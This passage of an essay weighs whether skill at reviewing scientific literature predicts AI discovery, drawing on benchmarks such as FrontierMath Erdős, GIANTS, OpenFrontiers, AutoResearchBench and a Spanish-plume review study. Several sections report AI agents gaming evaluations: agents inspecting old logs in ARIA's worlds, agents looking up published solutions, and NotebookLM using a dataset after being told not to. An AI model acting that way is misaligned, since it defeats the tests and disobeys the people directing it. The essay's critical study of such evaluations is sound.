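The withheld papers may also have been in the models' training data. One paper appeared at a 2025 conference, and Du and Chung used models from 2026. Memory could have helped Station, but it can't be the only reason for Station's advantage, since the rival systems used some of the same models and recovered less than 20% of that paper's findings.

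A separate test, in which no paper was withheld, is more convincing on this point. With only a brief summary of earlier work, the agents studied subliminal learning, in which one language model passes on a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another through unrelated data such as strings of numbers. They found that the trait transfers best when the part of the model being trained is neither too small nor too large. Human researchers reported the same result in a paper released after the agents' training data ended. The agents also found a way to restore the transfer where it had failed, which Du and Chung believe is new. People picked out these findings from the agents' output and compared them with related work.

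The agents were much worse at choosing questions. A researcher who co-wrote one of the original papers rated 24 proposals that went beyond that paper's findings, and scored 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they concentrated on minor details. Boote and Beile would have predicted this of researchers who don't know their field. But the ratings are one person's opinion, and nobody rated proposals from agents that had access to the literature.

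### Open problems at 300 dollars each

Mathematics offers a stricter test because a proof checker can determine whether an answer is correct. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models 68 conjectures from the problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all of them open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language for formal proofs that a computer can check. The study also reports the failures, which most AI companies' announcements of mathematical results, including OpenAI's in 2026, do not.

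A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models solved none. One concerns the number of distinct primes that divide at least one sum of two different numbers from a set of *n* natural numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this count is at least a constant times log *n*, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster than log *n*. Astra proved that it is at least a constant times √*n*, which is far larger for big sets. The proof used elementary methods and cost $247.

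Astra solved three more problems in further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. One was a question about sets of numbers, which Erdős first asked in 1931. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computation across all the attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the main test.

The models couldn't search the web, but they had an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, so we can't count Astra's proofs as discoveries made without access to literature. However, Adamczewski had tried the same collection on OEIS Open, a similar benchmark of open conjectures about integer sequences. There, agents with the papers did no better than a basic agent with minimal tools.

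This is close to the controlled comparison that would refute the practical claim, and the result favours the view that discovery does not require reading the literature. The result is not decisive, because the agents may have used the papers poorly, many of the OEIS conjectures may not have needed them, and the models had already learned a great deal of mathematics in training.

### The objection from knowledge absorbed in training

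Defenders of the literature-first view can reply that somebody had already done the reading in each of these cases. AlphaEvolve's language model learned from a vast amount of human writing, including code and research. When it proposes a better search program, it draws on methods that people spent decades developing. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. Astra presumably couldn't have found a starting point without what it had already learned.

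People who knew the field also did much of the work before the search started. In the matrix example, they knew that the record to beat was 49 multiplications, that saving one would matter, and how to turn the problem into a list of coefficients that a computer could check. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose the 68 conjectures from 652 open ones for their difficulty and interest. Stephen Chung, one of Station's two creators, had co-written one of the papers whose findings the agents were trying to recover. On this account, generating and testing come at the end of a long process that began with the literature, and they seem self-sufficient only when the earlier work is overlooked.

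The obvious reply is that all this shows that discovery requires knowledge, which is different from skill at reviewing. A model can have learned a field and still be bad at finding and comparing sources. If discovery requires only the knowledge, a system's score on literature reviews is weak evidence of how close it is to making discoveries.

I find this reply persuasive for what a model absorbs in training. It also fits the OEIS Open result, since access to papers would add little if the model already knew what it needed from them. Adam is an even better case, because it had no such training and its designers gave it only a small, selected body of facts. But knowledge from training goes out of date, so a system working in a fast-moving field would eventually need a way to update it.

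The reply works less well for the human contribution. To select the problems, Bloom drew on knowledge of what mathematicians had tried on each one, which is much closer to reviewing literature. A system that had to choose its own problems would need some substitute for that knowledge. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics.

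### When testing is expensive

A simple calculation shows why the cost of testing matters so much. Suppose each attempt costs *c*, including the cost of producing the candidate, and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected cost of a success is then *c*/*p*. If reading costs *r* and raises the probability of success to *q*, it is worth doing when

*r* < *c* × (1/*p* − 1/*q*)

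If reading the literature raises an attempt's chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 100, it saves 900 attempts on average. That saving is worth $9 million if each attempt costs $10,000, but only $9 if each costs one cent, which might not cover the cost of the reading.

Attempts can be expensive even when checking the results is cheap. Checking a Lean proof costs very little, but Astra succeeds in only about 3% of attempts at $300 each, so each solution costs roughly $10,000. Checks can also be slow but still practical. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search in which scoring each program took about five hours on one graphics processor. The researchers then had to verify the final answer separately in exact arithmetic, because rounding errors could have made it look better than it was.

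*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where systems can generate and score large numbers of candidates, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Tests are slow even in yeast, which grows quickly. Each experiment in Brunnsåker and colleagues' system included 20 hours of growth, so testing all 1,933 hypotheses one after another would take about 4.4 years for the growth alone. The system therefore had to rank them first, using measurements that other researchers had published.

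Experiments on people are slower still. Finding the best zinc treatment for colds by trial and error would require a new randomised trial for each dose and type of zinc, so it would be sensible to read the 34 existing trials first.

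## The argument that reviewing and discovering are different skills

Someone can agree that a system should read the 34 zinc trials before anyone pays for another, and still doubt that reading them well brings the system closer to making discoveries. On this view, a good review describes what researchers in a field believe, but the most important discoveries come from questioning those beliefs. A system could summarise everything known about a subject without ever doing this. OpenAI's deep research agent would then be a useful product, but not a step towards AI that does science.

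### Good students and good researchers

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued for this view from his own career. He got top marks throughout school and could predict what examiners would ask. As a doctoral student, he found that he was a mediocre researcher. He could rarely invent anything that wasn't already in a book, and he struggled to question what he had learned. He concluded that Newton and Einstein stood out because they could ask questions that nobody else had thought of or dared to ask, not just because they were better students.

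Wolf's clearest example is Copernicus, who proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun when the accepted view was the reverse. Silver and Sutton warned that a model trained on the books of that time would have learned the mistakes in them. Wolf thinks current models are like good students because they fill in gaps between things people already know. He also complains that developers measure progress with very hard exams whose answers are already known. Fortune (2025) reported that he compares original science to inventing the game of Go, which he considers harder than mastering it.

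Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said similar things. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he thinks it isn't enough for AI to solve a conjecture, and that it would have to produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own. He also points out that a system can search the internet, but what it finds doesn't change the model and is gone after the session. This may be a reason why reviewing helps people more than machines. A student who spends a year reading ends up with a better sense of the field, whereas a model that has written 100 reviews has the same weights as before. (Developers can partly get around this by storing notes, as Du and Chung did with the archive in Station.)

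Wolf's evidence is weak. He lists famous people who struggled as students but leaves out those who did well and the many poor students who never discovered anything. He also suggests that he was no Einstein partly because he was good at school. If the same were true of AI systems, training them to review faithfully might make them worse at discovery, but one person's career is too little evidence for that.

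Wolf's argument is also about a rare kind of discovery, the shifts in thinking that happen once or twice a year and usually win Nobel prizes. He expects AI to produce unusually elegant mathematical proofs, but he doesn't count those as breakthroughs of this kind. Automated discovery also includes much smaller results, such as the partial protection that aminoadipate gives yeast against formic acid, so Wolf could be right about such shifts and still be wrong about most research.

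### Einstein's review of 1907

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction works out what follows from given premises, induction infers a general rule from many cases, and abduction invents a hypothesis to explain something surprising. He thinks language models are good at induction and are rapidly getting good at deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the kind of abduction that produces new scientific theories.

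His main example is Einstein's theory of general relativity, which replaced Newton's account of gravity in 1915. Newton's theory fit the evidence well. Experiments had confirmed, to about one part in a billion, its assumption that an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A careful reviewer would have seen no need for a new theory, and a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce.

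Reading about a surprising result doesn't settle what to conclude from it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter, which would hide the effect. Einstein instead proposed special relativity, which doesn't need an ether. A good review would have reported the experiment accurately, but it wouldn't have shown physicists which of these approaches to take.

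But an episode in Zahavy's own history counts against a sharp separation. In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark commissioned Einstein to write a comprehensive review of relativity. Einstein checked whether each established branch of physics fitted his new ideas about space and time. While finishing the review, he wanted to extend the theory to accelerated motion, and he had what he later called his "happiest thought", that acceleration mimics gravity. This began the work that led to general relativity. Many people have written reviews without having such a thought, but this review seems to have helped Einstein have his.

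Zahavy also concedes that an AI system searching the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly have noticed that the constant speed of light in James Clerk Maxwell's equations conflicts with Newton's absolute time. Comparing sources is part of reviewing, so a system that reviews well enough might at least find the problem to solve. He thinks the hard part is choosing new axioms that resolve the conflict, which Einstein did with thought experiments based on physical experience. To address this, Zahavy suggests giving AI systems realistic simulations of the physical world. His case study is good evidence about how Einstein worked, but much weaker evidence that no language model could reach the same theory another way.

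Being willing to doubt accepted theories isn't enough either. Vulcan was a reasonable guess, because astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 by looking for a planet that would explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit. A system that rejected Newton's theory of gravity whenever a planet strayed from its predicted path would have been right about Mercury but wrong about Uranus.

### The reply from Darwin

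An online essay, *Do It Like Darwin*, answers Zahavy with the example of the theory of evolution by natural selection, arguing that its main ingredients were already available. The geologist Charles Lyell had argued that slow natural processes shaped the Earth over immense periods. Breeders had produced very different dogs and pigeons by choosing which animals reproduced. Thomas Malthus had argued that populations tend to outgrow their food supply. Darwin put these together without anyone first having to run a new experiment, and according to the essay he had the theory by 1838.

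Readers of the essay objected that Darwin was a bad example because he had collected a great deal of new evidence on his voyage on HMS *Beagle*, including evidence about the Galápagos finches. The author replied that Darwin had at least relied on other people's geology, but retracted this when a reader pointed out that Darwin had done a lot of geology himself. The author still maintains that somebody *could* have reached the theory from existing data, whether or not Darwin did. Another objection is that this is much easier to believe with hindsight. Other theories might have fitted the data of the 1830s equally well, and the theory's ingredients seem to belong together mainly to people who already know it.

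If the author is right, the case shows that published knowledge can be enough raw material for a great discovery, which seriously challenges the view that new theories always need new experiments. It gives less support to the literature-review test. Other naturalists could read Lyell and Malthus and knew about breeding, but very few of them thought of natural selection, so access to the books doesn't explain why Darwin did.

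Darwin's reading was also very different from literature synthesis. A conventional review on the origin of species would probably have excluded pigeon breeding and an essay on human population, much as Cochrane's reviewers excluded trials that mixed zinc with other minerals. Recognising that breeding and population were relevant was a large part of the discovery. Darwin's theory combined earlier ideas, so it is a good example of synthesis in the broad sense, but not in the narrow sense that makes OpenAI's product relevant.

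### Hiding the answer

In a rediscovery test, researchers give an AI system only the knowledge that was available before a discovery and see whether it makes that discovery. Nobody can run a similar test on scientists of the past, for example by giving Darwin's reading list to 1,000 other naturalists of the 1830s and counting how many arrive at natural selection.

Hassabis has proposed the best-known test of this kind. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard success as a sign of AGI. Wolf ends his essay by similarly suggesting that a model be tested on a recent discovery it can't yet know about, to see whether it starts asking the right questions.

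The 1911 cutoff matters because Einstein had already published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, so it could be in the system's training data. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. Passing Hassabis's test would therefore be impressive, but it wouldn't refute Zahavy. To refute him, a system would have to pass with training data that stopped before the 1907 review.

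Some researchers have begun to build models that could take such tests. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), trained only on text from before 1931. They measured how well the model predicted newspaper descriptions of historical events. This can help detect leaks of later text into the training data, since a model trained without such text should predict later events less well.

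According to Willison (2026), talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text. Its cutoff is 1931, the date before which American works are out of copyright. This cutoff makes the model unsuitable for Hassabis's test, because English books explaining general relativity had been in print for more than a decade by then. An English-only model would also be at a disadvantage in earlier physics, since Einstein and many of his colleagues published in German.

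The researcher Michael Hla chose an earlier date. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes how he trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, to see whether it could work out quantum mechanics. The earlier cutoff keeps the answer out of the training data, but it also leaves less text to train on. Hla's model had about a twelfth as much text as talkie, and AI Productivity cites estimates that models like GPT-4 have over a trillion parameters. A model as small as Hla's may fail to work out quantum mechanics simply because it is bad at physics.

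Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead keep the modern model and, in *AInstein*, rewrite landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without the field's vocabulary, so that the model can't just recite what it remembers. But whoever writes the puzzle already knows the solution, and the puzzle gives the model a problem that Einstein had to notice for himself.

### Predicting a paper from its parents

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary papers instead of scientific revolutions and provides much more data. It tests whether a language model can predict a paper's main idea from its "parents", two earlier papers that it builds on. For example, the parents of the paper on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, might be one paper on deep neural networks and another on learning by self-play.

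They built the test in four steps:

1. They collected 17,839 papers, each with at least two citations, from fields including computer science, physics, economics and biology.
2. A language model read each paper, picked two parents and explained how the paper combined them.
3. Language models summarised the parents and rewrote the explanation as a standalone insight.
4. The model under test saw only the two summaries and wrote its own insight, which another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared with the real one and scored from 1 to 10.

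The main test used 7,504 papers published after 1 July 2023. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 4.75 on average. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.65 and 4.43. On the scoring guide, scores in this range mean the insight is on the right topic but misses the paper's central contribution.

He-Yueya and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B for this task on 10,335 earlier papers about language technology. The model wrote eight insights for each pair of parents, a judge scored how similar each was to the real insight, and training made answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The resulting model, GIANTS-4B, scored 5.97, 35% above Gemini 3 Pro. It also did best in all 16 fields, although it had trained on only one. Training the model to imitate the real insights instead helped much less, with a score of 5.01.

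This gives the different-skills position some support. The test supplies summaries of the relevant papers, so it removes the need to search and most of the need to read. What remains is a small-scale version of the step that Wolf thinks good students can't take, and two of the leading models of 2025 were no better at it than a small one. But GIANTS-4B may have gained points by learning what sort of insight the judge rewarded, and the Gemini models may have lost points because they hadn't learned this. And if the improvement is real, it came from training on published papers, which is a problem for the view that learning from the literature can only produce better students.

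### Rediscovering recent proofs

Rediscovery tests can be graded more strictly in mathematics. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) assembled 200 research problems, 110 of which were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. Each problem has a formal statement in Lean, and a solution counts only if two independent programs accept the proof.

Yao and colleagues tested seven AI agents on 40 of the solved problems, with three hours for each attempt, under three conditions. In the first, the agents had no access to outside sources. In the second, they could search papers, Wikipedia and a mathematics forum, but only for material from before 6 January 2026, which predates all the known solutions. In the third, they had the live web. Many agents gave up within minutes, so the researchers also ran a version in which they kept prompting the agents to continue. These are the numbers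 of problems solved in that version:

| Agent's model | No sources | Sources from before the solutions | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Agents scored high with the live web mostly because they looked up the answers. Across both versions of the experiment, they solved 181 problems with the live web, and in 167 of those cases they had opened a page with a known solution. They failed to solve one of Erdős's problems in all 28 attempts without such pages, but with the live web they solved it in 11 of 14 attempts, each time after opening the problem's web page or its discussion thread.

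The solutions the agents found without the live web were mostly modest. Three problems that people had solved with short constructions accounted for 44 of the 53 successes. The agents solved only one of the 21 problems with the highest rating for importance, and they solved it once.

Access to the earlier literature didn't help. Across both versions, the agents solved a total of 28 problems with no sources and 25 with sources that predated the solutions. The difference is too small to show that reading did harm, but the result agrees with Adamczewski's finding on OEIS Open that a library of papers didn't help.

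The agents were far better at finding and adapting a proof than at producing one, but this shows only that producing one is harder. The different-skills position also implies that ability at the first task is a poor predictor of ability at the second, and the table gives less support for that. The two models that solved the most problems with the live web also solved the most without sources, and the one that solved the fewest with the web solved none without. With only seven models this is weak evidence, and a generally better or more persistent model would do well at both tasks. Looking up a proof is also much narrower than reviewing a literature.

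### Leaks, hints and good ideas that score badly

The most obvious problem with a rediscovery test is that the system may have already seen the answer. Checking publication dates doesn't fully prevent this. AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solved problems in OpenFrontiers, and 46 of those involved OpenAI's models. A later OpenAI model might have learned from such a solution before anyone published it. When Yao and colleagues excluded these problems and those solved before the model's cutoff date, only 15 of the 40 remained for GPT-6.1-sol, which had solved 4 of them without sources.

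GIANTS has a similar weakness. Its test papers are later than the papers used to train GIANTS-4B, but Qwen3-4B came out in 2025, and its original training may have included many of the test papers. Such exposure should have raised the untrained models' scores, so it can't explain why they were so low. It is a bigger concern for the improvement from the extra training, which could have made it easier for the model to use what it had memorized.

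Agents can also find answers during the test instead of discovering them. ARIA (2026), a British research-funding agency, keeps answers out of the training data by inventing simulated worlds with hidden rules for agents to discover. In early runs, some agents found old logs and tried to inspect previous attempts instead of experimenting. Designers can also build the answer into a system without meaning to. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi recalls a 2009 claim that an algorithm had found laws of physics from experimental data without any prior knowledge of physics. Critics later argued that the algorithm's design already contained some of that knowledge.

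The choice of inputs is a subtler kind of hint. In GIANTS, the model that picked the two parent papers had read the later paper. A field with 1,000 papers contains 499,500 possible pairs, but the system being tested doesn't have to choose among them. He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge that they test only what happens after somebody has found the right papers. Darwin's case suggests that finding them may be much of the work. A system given summaries of Malthus and a pigeon breeder's manual, and asked what followed from them, would face a far easier problem than Darwin did.

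Another problem is that the grader in GIANTS scores each insight by its resemblance to one particular idea. Its scores agree fairly well with those of two doctoral students (a correlation of 0.76 on 60 insights), but the students were also rating resemblance. Nobody tested whether the insights were true. Any two papers could lead to several good ideas, and the grader compares against only one. Where several later papers had the same two parents, He-Yueya and colleagues kept only the most cited. A model could therefore get a low score for an idea that other researchers had published.

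Resemblance is a particularly bad measure of what Wolf cares about. A system that scores well on GIANTS is good at predicting what researchers were about to do anyway. Khosrowi points out that such predictions could speed up research but don't show that a system can expand it, and that a likely topic isn't necessarily a good one. Researchers may pursue an idea because it has funding, or because the right people already work together. A strange question that nobody would have asked gets no credit. A proof checker is fairer in this respect, since it accepts any valid proof, including one unlike the published solution. But someone has to state the problem first, so a proof checker can't test whether a system would have thought of the question.

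### What a pass or a failure would show

If a language model trained only on text from before 1907 produced general relativity, without being asked leading questions and without also producing thousands of wrong theories, Zahavy would be wrong about what such models can do, and Wolf would be wrong at least about what models can learn from existing knowledge. Reviewing and discovering could still be different skills, since this model might have both. The result would support the view that the skills are different only if the model were bad at reviewing the physics it had learned.

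A failure on its own would show even less. Nearly every physicist of the time had access to the same literature and also failed to find general relativity, and no one would conclude that they were incapable of research. Testing a system on many ordinary discoveries would be more useful, especially ones that several people made independently at about the same time, because those were evidently within reach.

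Researchers could then ask each system for an accurate review of what the field knew at the cutoff date and for the next discovery. If the systems that wrote better reviews also made more discoveries, even among systems of similar general ability, the literature-review test would be worth using. If reviews improved from one generation of systems to the next but discoveries stayed just as rare, that would support Wolf's argument much better than his school reports do.

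## How well AI systems review scientific literature

Neither of the public tests in OpenAI's announcement of deep research requires a literature review. OpenAI reported that deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has more than 3,000 expert-level multiple-choice and short-answer questions on subjects from classics to rocket science. Its earlier model o1 had scored 9.1%, but deep research had the advantage of being able to browse the web and run code. On GAIA, a set of practical questions that require browsing and reasoning, deep research averaged 67.4% with one attempt per question, up from 63.6% for the previous best system.

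A system can do well on both tests without comparing 34 trials or deciding which ones to trust. OpenAI also had experts judge the agent's work on longer tasks, and they said it had automated hours of difficult investigation. But OpenAI warned in the announcement that the agent might confuse rumours with authoritative information, and that it often failed to convey how uncertain it was. Both are failures in reviewing literature, and a higher score on Humanity's Last Exam wouldn't show whether anyone had fixed them.

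### Questions with the answer in a single paper

Tests that come closer to reviewing existed before the launch. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about obscure findings in recent papers. Each answer appears in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else. A system can decline to answer, and some questions have no answer.

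The same team, most of them at the research company FutureHouse, built an agent called PaperQA2 to answer such questions. It turns the question into a keyword search, splits the papers it finds into passages and picks out those most similar to the question. A language model summarises each passage in relation to the question and scores its relevance. The agent can also follow citations from useful papers, or search again with different words, before it writes an answer from the best summaries. It used about 14.5 papers per question.

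For comparison, nine people who had doctorates in biology or a related science, or were working towards one, answered subsets of the questions. They had about a week, could use any online tools, and were paid $3 to $12 per question. They got 67.7% of all questions right, and PaperQA2 got 66.0%. Excluding questions left unanswered, the people got 73.8% right and PaperQA2 got 85.2%. The word "superhuman" in the paper's title refers to this second result.

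These figures imply that the people declined about 8% of the questions, while PaperQA2 declined 22%. So the agent found about as many answers as they did and was more likely to decline when it hadn't found one. That is useful in a reviewer, but LitQA2 tests little else that a reviewer does. A single passage settles each question, so the agent doesn't have to weigh conflicting studies or compile a complete list of papers. According to *Aviary* (2024), which turned PaperQA2 into a training environment for other agents, 199 of the 248 questions are public, so newer models may have been trained on the answers, which would make their scores less meaningful.

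Skarlinski and colleagues set the agent two harder tasks. One was to write encyclopedia articles on 240 human genes, which cost about $4.48 each. Experts checked statements from them without knowing where each came from. A citation supported 83.0% of the agent's statements, compared with 61.5% in the matching Wikipedia articles. That is a good result, but specialists' review articles would have been a tougher comparison than Wikipedia.

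The agent also looked for contradictions, which is closer to comparing studies. In 93 biology papers, it flagged an average of 2.34 claims per paper as conflicting with other publications, and experts agreed with 70% of the flags they checked. The 70% figure measures how often the agent was right when it reported a contradiction, but not how many contradictions it missed.

### Long answers with citations

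Answering most scientific questions requires more than one paper. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced ScholarQABench, a test with 2,967 questions from experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine, along with 208 long answers. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote these answers, spending about an hour on each. The test scores answers on correctness, coverage, organisation and whether the citations support the text.

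The AI system OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, stored as passages of 250 words. It retrieves the 100 passages closest in meaning to the question, adds results from two other search services and uses a separate model to rank them all. A language model then drafts an answer and writes up to three comments on the draft, for example that it leaves out a type of result. OpenScholar searches again when needed to address a comment, revises the answer and checks that the claims have citations.

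Sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with 108 written by experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time when it used a small model that Asai and colleagues had trained, and 70% when it used GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4o without OpenScholar's search only 32% of the time. Without the search, GPT-4o also invented citations in 78% to 90% of cases, whereas OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as the experts'.

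OpenScholar won mostly on coverage and organisation, as one would expect against a person with only an hour. An hour is enough to write a good answer but far too little for a review like Cochrane's. Preference is also weak evidence of accuracy. GPT-4o without the search was still preferred to the expert's answer in about a third of comparisons, even though it usually invents references when asked for them.

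*Nature* published the OpenScholar work in 2026, but its results, like PaperQA2's, come from 2024 models, so they are better evidence about the tests than about current systems. Both systems looked at least as good as experts, but neither was asked to find all the relevant literature.

### Finding the complete set

AI systems score much lower on tests that do require everything. *AutoResearchBench* (2026) contains 1,000 questions about computer science papers, which agents answer by searching a collection of more than three million papers. In 600 of the questions, the agent has to identify one paper from indirect clues. For example, one question describes a paper in which the first three components of some learned vectors explain about a third of their variance, by an author who once wrote a preprint about predicting points along elongated shapes. For a tenth of the 600 questions, no matching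 paper exists, and the agent has to realise this.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 9.39% of them right. An agent that always replied that no such paper exists would be right slightly more often.

The other 400 questions ask for every paper that meets a list of conditions, and there are 9.23 such papers on average. The score is the number of papers on both the agent's list and the correct list, divided by the number on either. It combines recall *R* and precision *P* in one figure:

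score = 1 / (1/*R* + 1/*P* − 1)

Suppose nine papers qualify and an agent lists 27, three of which are right. Recall is 3/9 and precision is 3/27. The score is 3/33, or 9.1%, because 33 different papers either qualify or were listed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 9.31%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6.56%, second to last among the seven leading models, so skill at finding a single paper evidently doesn't guarantee skill at collecting a set.

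The AutoResearchBench Team ran three models with and without extended reasoning, and all three collected sets of papers better without it. Repeated attempts helped more when the task was to find a particular paper. With one attempt, Kimi-K2.5 found the right paper in 6.0% of cases, and with 16 attempts it found it at least once in 24.2%. But a researcher who doesn't know the answer would still have to work out which of the 16 was right.

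These scores are a weaker guide to ordinary reviewing than they seem. The designers avoided obvious clues, such as a paper's main claim or the name of its dataset, and reworded the rest so that keyword searches would fail. Reviewers rarely have to find a paper from such obscure clues. The models also date from early 2026, and their developers have since replaced them.

*TaxoBench* (2026) uses a more natural target, the papers that experts cite in their published surveys. The best of seven research agents found 20.92% of them. In a later run with three newer agents, the highest recall was 25.14%. The newer agents improved recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. Some of the missed papers must reflect differences in taste, because two experts writing on the same topic wouldn't cite identical papers. It is hard to believe that taste explains why agents missed three-quarters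 of the list, but measuring its effect would require a second expert's survey for comparison.

A low score in any of these tests could mean that the agent couldn't open the papers, opened them but disregarded them, or misunderstood them. To tell which, someone has to follow the same tools through one entire review.

### Searching for the Spanish plume

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, did this with a topic in meteorology. The Spanish plume is a layer of warm, dry air that flows over moister air and can set up severe storms in western Europe. Schultz led a 2025 review of how scientists use the term. He and his co-authors searched for the exact phrase and found 102 peer-reviewed articles published between 1968 and 2023. Four were about the plume itself, another 14 used it in a way that was integral to their argument,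 and the remaining 84 mentioned it in passing.

This review served as the answer key for six tools, all on entry-level paid plans. They were the research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude; the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, which run on the user's own computer and can use its browser; and NotebookLM, which works from documents the user uploads. The tools had to find the articles, interpret each one, write a synthesis and propose future research.

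Al Kalbani and colleagues didn't score NotebookLM's search, because it used the review's public dataset after they had told it not to. The other five tools found these numbers of articles. Only the coding agents repeated the search with a university library login:

| Tool | Found without login | Recall | Found with login | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 41% | 82 | 80% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | 39% | – | – |
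| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | 16% | – | – |
| Claude Code | 15 | 15% | 79 | 77% |
| Claude (web) | 7 | 7% | – | – |

Together, the five tools found 57 of the articles in the initial searches. Gemini reported finding 35 but named only 16, so it may have found more than it was credited with. Every article that the other four tools listed was in Schultz's set, so their precision was 100%, but they missed most of the literature. They did somewhat better on the 18 articles that discuss the plume substantially, finding between 4 and 12 of them.

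Without the login, Codex found almost three times as many articles as Claude Code. With the login, the gap shrank to three articles, which suggests that the larger gap came largely from differences in access rather than ability. For example, without the login, the American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles, while Codex could access the site and found eight. Most of these articles were free for anyone to read. The login got the agents past both such blocks and paywalls, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

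Even a reader with a login can't search the full text of every article. The magazine *Weather*, which published 35 of the articles, offers many of its older ones only as scanned images, so no search can match a phrase inside them. Web of Science, a large bibliographic database, searches titles, abstracts and keywords but not the full text. It returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", compared with 183 from Google Scholar.

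These barriers make a review less representative as well as smaller. Together, the tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Someone relying on them would get a review skewed towards recent work, with no sign that it was skewed.

Codex still missed 20 articles after the login. The comparison slightly favors the human reviewers because it defines Schultz's list as complete, so nobody knows what recall a second team of meteorologists would have achieved.

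### Reading all 102 articles

For the remaining tasks, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM all 102 articles, so access was no longer a problem. Each tool filled in a database with one row per article, including a supporting quotation and a judgement of how central the plume was to the article.

All three tools recognised the 18 substantial articles, but Codex also classed 66 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 65 and Claude Code 34. Of the 52 articles Claude Code labelled as substantial, 18 were, a precision of 35%. Codex's precision was 21% (18 of 84). Labelling every article as substantial, without reading any, would also have caught all 18, with a precision of 18%.

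Mistakes of this kind don't cause anything important to be missed if a person checks the results, but they do reduce the time saved. Someone checking every article that Codex flagged would read 84 articles instead of 102, while someone checking Claude Code's flags would read 52. The mistakes matter more when the tool continues without a person checking, because it will greatly overestimate how much research exists on the subject.

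The tools were much better at copying text than at making judgments. All 100 of Codex's quotations and all 101 of Claude Code's appeared word for word in the articles. NotebookLM altered the wording of seven of its 101 quotations and often gave the wrong page number.

### What two experts thought of the syntheses

Each of the three tools then wrote a synthesis on ten set themes, such as where the air comes from and what researchers disagree about. Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, an expert on severe storms who had no part in the 2025 review, graded them without knowing which tool had written which. They scored each theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria. These are the averages for two of the criteria, accuracy and insight:

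| Tool | Accuracy (Schultz) | Insight (Schultz) | Accuracy (Anderson-Frey) | Insight (Anderson-Frey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the syntheses were largely accurate but offered little insight. Their ratings support the claim about accuracy better than the claim about insight. Anderson-Frey found all three syntheses uninsightful, and called one "just a summary without any insights". But Schultz, who knows this literature as well as anyone, gave Claude Code a score of 4.2 for insight, almost the same as his score for its accuracy. Across all their ratings, the two experts gave the same score only 24% of the time.

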